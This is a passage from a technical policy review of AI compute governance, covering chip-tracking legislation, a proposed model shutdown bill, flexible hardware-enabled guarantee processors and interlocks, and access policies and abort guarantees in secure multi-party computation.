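The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

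This would be weak evidence on its own, because Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia has since acted in a way consistent with that account. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that on 30 November the company said it would make its Fleet Intelligence software mandatory for cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips. The software lets customers prove which chips they have and where those chips are, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has not given a start date.

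That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate. But smugglers have no reason to run the software, and the announcement doesn't show how well it withstands tampering.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares methods of locating chips on accuracy, security and whether regulators could verify and repeat them. CSET favours pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It expects such a system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost. It also concludes that the methods have significant shortcomings, and that these have had too little attention.

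CSET would let companies try different methods before the government mandates one, which is roughly what the June amendment allows. It also wants a certified third party to run the servers. A chip company running them would have a conflict of interest, because it would have to report its own customers. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. The amendment permits Commerce to keep a record of this but does not require it.

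*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in *Tech Policy Press*, is more hostile and argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. Its better point is that a chip's location doesn't show who uses or controls it. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Pings would be the same in both cases, because a remote user doesn't have to move the chip. Regulators would also need information about the customer.

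Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would be much closer to Petrie's gate, though how close depends on whether an unlicensed chip would be unable to compute or only unable to join a network.

### The July 2026 shutdown bill

Another US proposal deals directly with shutdowns, but of AI models rather than chips. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to throttle or shut down a model that cost at least $100 million to train. Incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, would be exempt. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

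Such an order is much more selective than Petrie's off-switch. A company could shut down one dangerous model while its other models kept running on the same chips, and it could act within seconds or minutes instead of waiting for an allowance to run out. But the order is effective only if the company obeys and its own switch works. Fines would do little to deter a thief who had copied the weights, or a foreign operator with no assets in the United States. A company that had released a model's weights for download couldn't recall the copies, whereas a chip without a licence would stop no matter whose model it was running.

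## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: a second processor that checks rules

Petrie's security blocks can stop a chip, but they cannot detect what it is computing. A related proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would place a second, smaller processor beside each AI accelerator to check its work against agreed rules. The idea came from David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described an early version, and the agency commissioned a fuller three-part report, published in April 2025.

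*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second processor, called the guarantee processor, mainly for agreements between rivals. Suppose two governments agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Neither wants the other's inspectors to read its code, and they may not trust any third party to do it. The guarantee processor would take the third party's place. It would have access to the details of the training run but release only a signed statement that the run stayed under the limit.

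### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

A guarantee processor could issue receipts for claims that the chip's owner wants to prove, or act as a gate and block work that breaks the rules. Its designers would publish the hardware design and the code so that rivals could look for backdoors and check randomly chosen chips against the design. The processor can be far simpler than the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest giving it enough computing power to double-check one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. Parties that still distrust each other could install three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result.

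In Dalrymple's original version, the chip would have checked every rule by itself and sent nothing to any authority. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this is probably infeasible, at least at first, because many rules depend on facts outside the chip. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the calculation doesn't show whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

The guarantee processor also needs physical protection, because physical access allowed researchers to forge Intel's attestations. The proposal puts the accelerator and the guarantee processor in a secure enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure uses seals and cameras to show that someone has opened it, which may be enough if inspectors visit and nobody needs to stop the misuse immediately. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects tampering and responds on its own. Its walls might contain a conductive mesh whose electrical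 properties change when cut, and a battery would keep the sensors running if a thief unplugged the chip. The enclosure could then erase its secret keys or destroy the accelerator by discharging capacitors into it. The proposal would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Building such an enclosure for AI chips is difficult. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to carry heat through the wall without giving an attacker a way in. Chips also fail often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Designers could seal a whole rack with spare chips inside, but an attacker who opened the enclosure could then reach every chip.

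Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though nobody knows what it would cost them per chip. A breakable enclosure could still be useful, because a state that wanted to do a large forbidden training run would have to open thousands of enclosures without leaving evidence for inspectors.

### Four ways to add the checks

| Route | Security | Speed |
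|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware: build the guarantee processor into the accelerator or its circuit board | Strongest, because signals inside a chip are hard to alter | Slowest: 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips |
| Retrofit: add or replace a component on finished hardware | Easier for an attacker to disconnect, so it relies more on the enclosure | 2–4 years if it fits existing systems easily |
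| Firmware: reprogram processors that the hardware already contains | Harder to replace than software, but open to some physical attacks and hard for outsiders to audit | Also 2–4 years if all goes well, with the manufacturer's help |
| Software: run the checks in an enclave on the server's main processor | Weakest against an owner with physical access | Fastest, since it uses existing enclaves |

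Like Verifiable Compute, the software route can document a training run but can't stop the owner from running other work on the same chips without the checks. Firmware could prevent this, but an attacker might disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature, causing it to accept an unauthorised version.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate for integrated hardware has two parts. They allow one to four years for manufacturers to add the feature to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation of chips to stop being useful for frontier development. The second range is based on the growth in Nvidia's installed computing power. If that growth slowed, older chips would remain important for longer.

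These figures count from when a manufacturer begins serious work, so one that began in December 2026 would complete the change between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finish the current wave of data centres, so they recommend starting with a retrofit.

### The interlock

A retrofitted guarantee processor could plug into a spare slot and read the accelerator's memory. But its requests would travel through other components, and a skilled attacker might make those components return false data. Petrie and Aarne's solution is an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. In this design, the wiring enforces Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked.

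The interlock encrypts outgoing data and gives the key only to interlocks on approved accelerators. If a rule limits a training run to 1,000 chips, the 1,001st gets no key and can't read what the others send. The guarantee processors also have a reliable record of which chips are working together, which is important because a single chip in a huge training run appears only to be multiplying matrices.

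With an interlock, a verifier doesn't need to trust the data the accelerator reports about its work, because the interlock handles the inputs and outputs and the guarantee processor can repeat some of the calculations to check the outputs. A rival state could therefore accept a chip whose internal design is a trade secret, and engineers could adapt the interlock to new accelerators more easily.

How much the interlock covers depends on where it sits. On Nvidia's H100, about 3,000 gigabytes per second pass between the processor and its memory, 900 over the fast links between neighbouring chips (NVLink), and 128 over the connection towards the wider network. Petrie and Aarne assume that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte and that the H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. For NVLink, the share of the chip's computing power is:

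900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

The same calculation gives about 11% for memory traffic and 0.5% for the network connection. Dedicated circuits could probably do the encryption more efficiently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls it an open question how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. These estimates answer only part of that question because they cover encryption but not added delay.

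Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the interlock in the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre, because another manufacturer can replace that controller. But in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 accelerators exchange data over NVLink without using it. An interlock there could treat the rack as one very large accelerator, but it would have no direct record of how the 72 chips divided the work. To find out, the guarantee processor would have to read their memory, and an attacker might be able to fake those readings.

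### Counting the operations in a training run

Suppose the rule is the limit of 10²⁶ operations, and a developer trains a model on thousands of accelerators. The developer's software declares each operation as the accelerator performs it, for example "multiply these two blocks of data and store the result here". The software could instead declare the whole plan in advance, so the guarantee processor could reject a forbidden run before it starts. Declaring the plan in advance doesn't work for models whose next calculation depends on the data.

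The guarantee processor then recomputes a random sample of the declared results. If it rechecked one operation in 192, a developer who falsified 100 operations would have about a 41% chance of getting caught. With 1,000 false operations, the chance would be over 99%. These odds assume that the processor gets the true data and that the accelerator can't predict which operations it will check.

The chips combine their counts as follows:

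1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on to clear its stored data. Each interlock creates a new identifier for its accelerator and sets that accelerator's count to zero.
2. While the accelerator works, the interlock adds to the count.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its list of all the accelerators that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
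4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own list. If an accelerator is already there, it keeps the higher count.

Recording each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, giving 5,000. With separate entries, A's list shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

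A list covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes. That adds 3% to a one-gigabyte transfer but would be far larger than a small message, so Petrie and Aarne suggest summarising groups of chips where necessary. Copying the full record of declared operations to every chip would be impractical, since they estimate that 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of it every second.

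If the guarantee processor is configured to enforce the rule, it halts the workload at the limit of 10²⁶ operations. If it is configured only to verify, training continues, but the developer can't get a certificate that the model stayed under the limit.

A developer might try to get around a halt by saving the half-trained model and loading it into a supposedly new run as if it were ordinary training data. To guard against this, the interlock records a hash of any data from outside. Either an auditor must have inspected that data, perhaps by sampling it, or the hash must have been public for a set time, such as three months. Small amounts can enter without an explanation, but the interlock keeps a running total of them. A three-month wait between runs would not stop an evader, but it would add 27 months to training split into ten runs of 10²⁶ operations, because there would be nine waits.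 (Petrie and Aarne give 30 months because they count ten restarts.)

The second step is probably the weakest. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can get an accurate local count from the accelerator's performance counters, its power use or the programs sent to it. But the counters are part of the accelerator, and Ansari points out that manufacturers designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them. Relying on them requires some of the trust that the interlock was supposed to make unnecessary. A stricter interlock could count each accelerator as running at its maximum speed whenever it is on. This would overstate the total, but a developer couldn't lower it by tampering with the counters.

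### Who can change the rules, and who can halt whom

Rules for AI will need updating, and whoever controls the updates controls the chips. Petrie and Aarne propose quorum signing, which Petrie also proposes for licences. The guarantee processor would install new firmware only if enough authorised signers had approved it. The signers could be firms or regulators, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) focuses on major states, which it calls approvers.

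Each update would expire after, say, three months, so that owners couldn't keep old rules forever. A chip with an expired update locks down, so the design fails closed, much like Petrie's licences. An approver can therefore halt chips by refusing to sign, unless others can extend the current version. The table shows who could halt whom under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who could halt chips |
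|---|---|
| All approvers must sign each update, with no extensions | Any one approver could halt everyone's chips |
| All must sign new rules, but any one can extend the old ones | Only all the approvers together |
| All must sign new rules, and two of three can extend the old ones | Any two approvers |
| Seven of ten votes for new rules or an extension | Any four by refusing, while any seven could impose rules aimed at the other three |
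| Each chip needs a licence from the government where it operates | That government, one chip at a time |
| Verification only, with no enforced rules | Nobody, through the chip itself |

Letting any approver extend the old rules seems safest against blackmail, but it would also let a state agree to stricter rules in public and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. An operator who keeps two chains of receipts cheats in a similar way. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and blocks conflicting ones, but they leave the details to future research.

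In a worse case, a state finds a way to disable the checks on its own chips. It could then veto every update and extension, which would lock down its rivals' chips while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie warn that this possibility alone might make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

They compare enforcement with verification using a simple model of two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. An uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe, which is also worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that the first side to cheat wins the race, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

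1.5 × 0.9 × *p* < 1, or *p* < 0.74

The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, so a cheater needs only slightly better than even odds. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, because a side that detects cheating can respond at once. Under enforced rules, that side's chips would stay restricted until it found its own way around the checks. The drawback is that a verification agreement could collapse suddenly, leaving both sides free to use all their chips for work they had banned.

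### Cost and readiness

Petrie and Aarne target a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires the system, and 20% if it has high-level support. These are rough guesses at what developers would tolerate, and nobody has measured the cost of a complete system. Encrypting NVLink traffic on the accelerator's ordinary circuits would by itself exceed the typical target. Petrie and Aarne also outline a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million.

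In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-based mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Verifiable claims from flexHEGs got the third rating, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Counting operations on the chip and Petrie's off-switches did too. Ansari rated requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically as "speculative", which is a poor sign for the most ambitious uses of flexHEGs. Ansari also warns that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of security blocks, but creates a single point of failure.

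Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, which could help identify the type of workload. But measuring power from outside the accelerator doesn't test the harder parts of the proposal, which are the interlock and the updating of rules by several parties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats flexHEGs as a possible foundation for later controls and recommends developing simpler measures in parallel, such as licences that work offline.

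In July, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveyed eight proposals for international AI agreements but did not grade flexHEGs separately. Four of the eight include on-chip verification, and four include kill switches. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors, cameras, power measurements and on-chip checks together to be enough to control known facilities, partly because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. That makes flexHEGs less essential than they first appear, though they could allow permitted work to continue with fewer intrusive inspections.

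### Abuse of power

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a global system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". They would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips, leaving out personal devices, and require several states to agree on any new rule. They also argue that verification alone gives governments no new power to halt anyone's work, since the chip's owner always knows what the processor is verifying and can refuse. If governments come to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology, they will probably impose some oversight anyway, which flexHEGs could make less intrusive.

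These replies are only partly convincing. Joint approval protects the approving states from one another, but it does much less to protect their citizens or countries without a vote. The right to refuse also gives owners little protection if a government legally compels them to cooperate, which Petrie and colleagues accept might happen.

Dalrymple's original design would have permanently barred later rules from adding surveillance, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this. If updates are compulsory, whoever approves them could turn a verification system into an off-switch by signing new firmware. The strongest safeguard is therefore to let owners decline updates, which Petrie and colleagues see as the best way to preserve the spirit of the original design. However, nobody could then force an owner to accept a stricter rule or a security fix.

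Another option is a baseline that no update can remove, such as the right to run any computation on a small cluster. But if the baseline had a security flaw, the approvers couldn't fix it without the owners' cooperation.

### Chips outside the system

Millions of accelerators already exist without guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues argue that flexHEGs need to govern only the most powerful models, which take more computing power than a small stock of older chips can supply. Governments would register the remaining chips and monitor the factories that make new ones, and intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres. Retrofits could cover some existing hardware.

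This reply depends on finding the hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a facility with the power of 10,000 H100s if nobody has tried to conceal it. The cooling equipment of a 1,000-H100 facility looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-H100 facility fits in a 12-metre container.

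A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁶ limit in about ten months if each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Better algorithms will also reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model. Aarne and Petrie concede that rules on newer chips cannot solve the problem that older chips will then pose.

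## Access policies in secure multi-party computation

Every gate built into a chip depends on hardware that the chip's owner might tamper with. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can enforce rules without special hardware, because each party holds only a piece of the data. If the protocol needs every party to take part, any one of them can stop a forbidden computation by refusing.

More and Alber (2022), in *YOU SHALL NOT COMPUTE on my Data*, applied this idea to KRAKEN, a marketplace where people sell computations on their personal data, such as smartwatch readings, without giving buyers the data. In the original design, sellers had little control over who bought a computation or what it calculated.

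### Checking the buyer before the run

With More and Alber's extension, a sale goes as follows:

1. The seller writes a policy, splits the data into shares and adds a hash of the policy. The seller encrypts this package for the computing nodes and uploads it to a public cloud.
2. The buyer chooses some datasets and a computation, and supplies signed credentials, such as proof of being a public university.
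3. Each node decrypts its packages, hashes the policies that the marketplace sent, and compares the results with the hashes in the packages.
4. Each node checks that the credentials all belong to one buyer and satisfy every seller's policy.
5. If everything passes, the nodes start the MPC. They encrypt their shares of the result with the public key in the buyer's credential, so only the buyer can combine them.

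The comparison of hashes is necessary because the marketplace stores the policies in plain text and could otherwise send the nodes a laxer one.

More and Alber give a sample policy that lets public universities train machine-learning models and private research institutes compute simple statistics. It also sets a minimum number of records to keep the result from exposing one person's data. The paper's text puts this minimum at 100, which differs harmlessly from the code. The nodes enforce the code, which requires more than 100 records, so they would reject a buyer with exactly 100.

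A minimum count is also weak protection on its own. A buyer who can upload records could meet the minimum by combining 100 invented records with one real one, then subtract the invented values from the total to recover the real value. The policy would also need to restrict who supplies the other records.

More and Alber put the overhead at around two seconds in their introduction and at one to ten seconds in their evaluation. They timed the policy software on a 2018 laptop:

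| Policies | Conditions in each policy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.08 seconds |
| 1 | 100 | 0.12 seconds |
| 100 | 3 | 7.68 seconds |
| 100 | 100 | 10.16 seconds |

The number of policies affects evaluation time far more than their length does, so nodes should merge policies before evaluating them. Online lookups add time, such as 0.3 seconds to fetch the EU's list of trusted credential issuers, but nodes can store the results. A gate that takes ten seconds adds little to a training run that takes hours, but it could take longer than computing a simple statistic, which takes a few seconds.

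KRAKEN's protocol requires every node to take part and keeps the data secret as long as at least one is honest. That honest node will refuse to start a forbidden computation, and the others can't compute anything without it. If every node is dishonest, they can bypass the policy, but they could also combine their shares and read the data.

These nodes check credentials, the number of records and the type of computation, but never the data itself, so a rule about the data has to run inside the MPC.

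### Adding and comparing hidden numbers

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have treated 12, 7 and 9 patients with a rare disease. They want to publish the total, but only if it is at least 20, because a small total might help someone identify a patient. Each hospital splits its count into three random-looking shares that add up to the count modulo 101, meaning that dividing the sum of the shares by 101 leaves the count as the remainder.

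| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 40 | 85 | 89 | 12 |
| B's count | 15 | 60 | 33 | 7 |
| C's count | 70 | 22 | 18 | 9 |
| Sum of shares | 24 | 66 | 39 | 28 |

Once the hospitals have handed out the shares, each adds up its own column without communicating with the others. Hospital A, for example, calculates 40 + 15 + 70 = 125, which is 24 modulo 101. The three sums add up to 129, or 28 modulo 101, which is the correct total. The method works because adding down the columns first gives the same total as adding across the rows first.

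No hospital can compare the total with 20 on its own. A's 24 is compatible with every total from 0 to 100. If C held 30 instead of 39, the total would be 19 and the hospitals should withhold it, but A and B would hold the same numbers. The hospitals therefore have to exchange messages without revealing the total.

One method uses a random number *r* that no hospital knows. The hospitals prepare it in advance and hold it in shares, both as a whole number and as separate bits. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MPC protocols, describes several uses for such numbers. Suppose *r* is 50. The hospitals add it to the hidden total and open the result, 78. This reveals nothing about the total, because for any total there is some *r* that would produce 78. The hospitals can then test *r* instead of the total, because the total is below 20 exactly when *r* is between 59 and 78.

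To test that range, the hospitals have to work on the hidden bits of *r*, which involves multiplying them. Multiplication isn't local. If x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and y = y₁ + y₂ + y₃, then the product xy includes terms such as x₁y₂, and no hospital holds both x₁ and y₂. The standard solution is another set of prepared random numbers, a, b and c, where c = ab. The hospitals open d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and then calculate shares of

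xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Since d and e are public, each hospital can do the rest of the calculation locally. But each opening requires a round of messages, and a comparison takes several rounds. The comparison outputs a hidden bit, which is 1 if the total is at least 20 and 0 otherwise. The hospitals multiply this bit by the total and open the product. Here they get 28, but they would have got 0 if the total had been 19.

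De Viti and colleagues benchmarked 25 protocols and found that none was best overall. Protocols that work on whole numbers are generally better at multiplication, while those that work on bits are often better at comparisons. The wrong choice can make a program much slower. In one sorting test, some bit-based protocols took about 35 times as long as the fastest protocol, even though they sent less data. Adding a comparison to a program that otherwise only adds and multiplies may therefore change which protocol the parties should use.

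### Cerebro's policies on release

*Cerebro* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) is a platform for organisations that want to train a model on their combined data. In one example, competing banks want to detect money laundering. The banks agree on the policy code before the run, although numbers in it, such as a minimum accuracy, can stay secret. The policy runs inside the MPC after training. If the check fails, the program replaces the model's weights with zeros before any bank can see them.

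This allows some unusual rules. A bank might agree to release the model only if no rival benefits much more than it does. Let *a* be the accuracy of a bank's existing model and *b* the accuracy of the joint model on that bank's test data. Bank *i* can require, for every rival *j*, that

b_j − a_j < x(b_i − a_i)

If *x* is 0.5 and bank *i* gains six percentage points, each rival must gain less than three. However, each bank supplies its own *a*, so a rival that wants the model could overstate the accuracy of its existing model to make its gain look smaller.

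In Zheng and colleagues' tests, training a simple model on 27,000 records took about an hour. Testing its accuracy for a release policy took another 257 seconds. A different policy, which adds random noise to the weights to limit what they reveal about individual records, took 1.2 seconds.

These timings are for the semi-honest setting, where every party follows the protocol but may study the messages it receives. That is an optimistic assumption about competing banks. Malicious security, which also protects against parties that break the protocol, made training up to 3,300 times slower with one type of MPC. At that rate, the one-hour run would take more than four months.

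### Choosing where to put the gate

| Position | What the gate can check | Main cost | What a refusal reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Programs, credentials and record counts | Usually seconds of ordinary computing | Nothing about the hidden data |
| During the run | Inputs and intermediate values, while they stay hidden | Extra rounds of messages | At least one fact about the data |
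| At release | The finished result, still in shares | The whole computation plus the check | At least one fact about the result |

The hospitals could use all three. Before the run, they would check that everyone was using the agreed program. During the run, they could test that no count was implausibly large. They can check the rule about the total only after adding the counts, just as Cerebro can test a model's accuracy only after training it. At release, each hospital can also withhold its share of the result until it has checked, for example, that the group hasn't exceeded a limit on the number of runs.

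It seems best to do as much of the checking as possible before the run, since a hidden check that fails early doesn't save any work. Ye and Delaware (2023) explain in *TAYPSI* that a program with a hidden condition has to run both branches, because anyone who saw which branch ran would learn the condition. If C's count fails a hidden test at the start, the hospitals can either finish a run that will produce only a zero or reveal the test result and stop. Stopping saves time but lets everyone know that the test failed.

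Ye and Delaware also note that most MPC languages mix the privacy policy into the program, so an auditor has to read the whole program to find out what it protects. Their language, Taypsi, separates the policy from the program and compiles them together. This is particularly useful for rules about combinations of data. For example, they interpret HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as allowing a program to share a patient's identity or medical data, but not both.

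An enclave could apply rules like these much faster, but the hospitals would then have to trust its manufacturer.

### What a refusal gives away

If the hospitals open a zero, they all learn that the total is below 20. Hospital A, which entered 12, also learns that B and C have at most seven patients between them. If A had falsely entered 19, it would learn from a refusal that B and C have no patients.

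An approved result reveals more, because A can subtract its own 12 patients from the published 28 to learn that B and C have 16 together, and B and C can pool their counts to find A's 12. The threshold makes it harder for the public to identify a patient but does little to protect the hospitals from one another.

Repeated runs make the problem worse. Suppose the counts are 12, 3 and 2, so the hospitals withhold the total of 17. If A persuades the others to try again and enters 15 this time, the total reaches 20, which is high enough to release. A then subtracts 15 and learns that the others have five patients. The hospitals can prevent this by limiting the number of runs and requiring everyone to enter the same data each time.

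*Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation* (Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues, 2012) notes that most research on MPC takes the function as given and leaves open how the parties should decide whether it is safe to compute. The paper proposes belief tracking, which estimates what each party could infer about the others' inputs. A gate could use this estimate to refuse a computation if a party would learn too much. But if the decision depends on the actual inputs, a refusal also reveals information about them. A gate can avoid this by considering every input the parties might plausibly have, though it will then refuse many computations that would have been harmless.

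Receipts can spread the leak further, because anyone who reads a signed record that the hospitals withheld this total learns that it was below 20. The hospitals may therefore want to show refusals only to an auditor.

### Who can halt the run, and who already knows the answer

Most MPC protocols offer security with abort, which means that honest parties either get the correct result or stop without one. Suppose the total has passed its check and, for simplicity, the hospitals still hold the shares 24, 66 and 39. To open the total, each hospital is supposed to send its share to the others. Hospital C waits for 24 and 66, adds its own 39, learns that the total is 28 and sends nothing. A and B get no result, and C can do the same next time.

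On a network of private links, C could also send its share to A but not to B. *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts* (Bartusek, Bergamaschi et al., 2024) studies this weaker guarantee, called selective abort, in which some honest parties may get the result while others stop. It proves that communication must grow at least in proportion to n²/h, where *n* is the number of parties and *h* is the number known to be honest. With 100 parties, assuming 10 are honest instead of 50 raises this minimum about fivefold.

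A protocol is fair if either every party gets the result or none does. The hospitals might try revealing the total gradually, but Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that no such method works for every computation. Cleve considered two computers that exchange messages to agree on a random bit. At every step, each computer has a fallback bit that it will output if the other quits. The two fallback bits are independent before the computers communicate and usually match by the end, so at some step one computer must learn something about the outcome before the other does.

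A cheater can exploit this by quitting one step earlier or later depending on its own fallback bit. Cleve defines 4r + 1 cheating strategies for a protocol with *r* rounds and shows that at least one of them shifts the other computer's output by

ε ÷ (4r + 1)

where the honest computers agree with probability ½ + ε. If they always agree, ε is ½, so a cheater can shift a ten-round coin flip by at least 1.2 percentage points. More rounds reduce this minimum but never eliminate it. The cheater doesn't need to break any cryptography.

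Cleve extends the proof to larger groups by treating them as two blocs. Beimel, Omri and Orlov state the result in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, writing that malicious parties can bias the coin by an amount of order 1/r if they make up at least half the group. A coin flip is one of the simplest joint computations, so no protocol can guarantee fairness for every computation without an honest majority. Some functions can still be computed fairly without one.

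With an honest majority, the parties can have guaranteed output delivery, meaning that the honest ones always get the result. If the hospitals chose shares that let any two of them reconstruct the total, C could no longer block the result by staying silent, but A and B could combine their shares to read C's count or run a computation that C had refused. The data marketplace protocol needs every node, so a single node can block any run, whether it is an honest node stopping a forbidden run or a dishonest node stopping a legitimate one. Parties have to decide whether they are more worried about forbidden runs going ahead or legitimate runs being blocked.

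| Guarantee | Who can halt the run | Who may know the result first | Who can be blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security with abort | Any party | The party that halts it | Possibly nobody |
| Identifiable abort | Any party | The party that halts it | At least one cheater |
| Fairness | Depends on the protocol | Nobody can keep it from the others | Depends on the protocol |
| Guaranteed output | Nobody, while enough parties are honest | Nobody gains by quitting | Blame isn't needed to get the result |

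### Why it is hard to name the cheater

When a hospital sends nothing, it is obvious who is responsible, but not whether the hospital acted on purpose or lost power. False messages are harder to trace. Many protocols attach a hidden tag to each value, equal to the value multiplied by a secret key that the parties hold only in shares. If the key is 7, the tag for 28 is 7 × 28 = 196, which is 95 modulo 101.

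Suppose C adds 3 to its share, so the total opens as 31. The correct tag would now be 15, but C doesn't know the key, so it can't work out how to adjust the tag. Real protocols use much larger numbers, so C would have almost no chance of guessing. The check fails and the hospitals stop. The failure shows that something in the sum is wrong, but any of the three hospitals could have caused it, and C can report the problem just as the others can.

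Identifiable abort requires the protocol to expose at least one cheater. The others can then exclude that party and try again, which makes repeated sabotage harder. *SLIDE* (2026), a protocol for shuffling secret-shared data, uses this kind of identification as a step towards guaranteed output.

### Continuing without the cheater

Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference*, designed a protocol that names a cheating server and continues without restarting, even if most of the servers are dishonest. A client outsources a computation to several servers, with help from a third party:

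1. The client gives each server one share of the input. Every server also gets a commitment to each share and an encrypted copy of it. The third party gets the commitments and the decryption keys.
2. As the servers calculate with their shares, they apply the same operations to the commitments and the encrypted copies. The cryptography allows this without opening them.
3. When a server reveals a value, the others compare it with the updated commitment. A false value doesn't match.
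4. The others report the mismatch to the third party, which checks it and publishes the cheating server's decryption key.
5. The remaining servers decrypt the cheater's share. One of them adds it to its own, and they continue from the same point.

With *n* servers, the protocol can tolerate up to *n* − 2 cheating servers. It aborts if *n* − 1 cheat, because if the third party exposed their shares, the remaining server could combine them with its own and read the input.

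This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because everyone has to trust the third party to follow the protocol and not to collude. The third party has all the keys and each server has all the encrypted shares, so the third party and a single server could together decrypt the input. Wang and colleagues also assume that the client is honest, so hospitals that distrust one another's inputs would need further checks.

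The researchers compared their protocol with SPDZ, a widely used family of protocols that offers only security with abort. They ran a small neural network and a simple breast tumour classifier on three servers.

| Test | SPDZ family | Wang and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, time per input | 0.0036 seconds | 0.227 seconds |
| Tumour model, servers close together | 0.0047–0.0051 seconds | 0.077 seconds |
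| Tumour model, servers in three US regions | 0.416–0.417 seconds | 0.111 seconds |
| Tumour model, total data sent | 0.31 megabytes | 6.75 megabytes |
| Tumour model, rounds of messages per server | 15–21 | 1,860 |

On the neural network, the new protocol was about 63 times slower. Most of the slowdown comes from identifying cheaters, since an earlier protocol that identifies them took 0.135 seconds. That protocol can't continue without the cheaters when most servers are dishonest.

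The new protocol's better times for distant servers are averages over a large batch of inputs, which spreads out the network delay. If each round took 30 milliseconds, 1,860 rounds would take about 56 seconds, so the protocol is probably a poor choice for a single urgent request.

Recovering a cheating server's share took 0.096 seconds per input. Recovery and the remaining work on two servers together took 0.211 seconds, slightly less than the 0.227 seconds with three honest servers, because there was one fewer server to coordinate. With three servers, the protocol can recover from only one cheating server.

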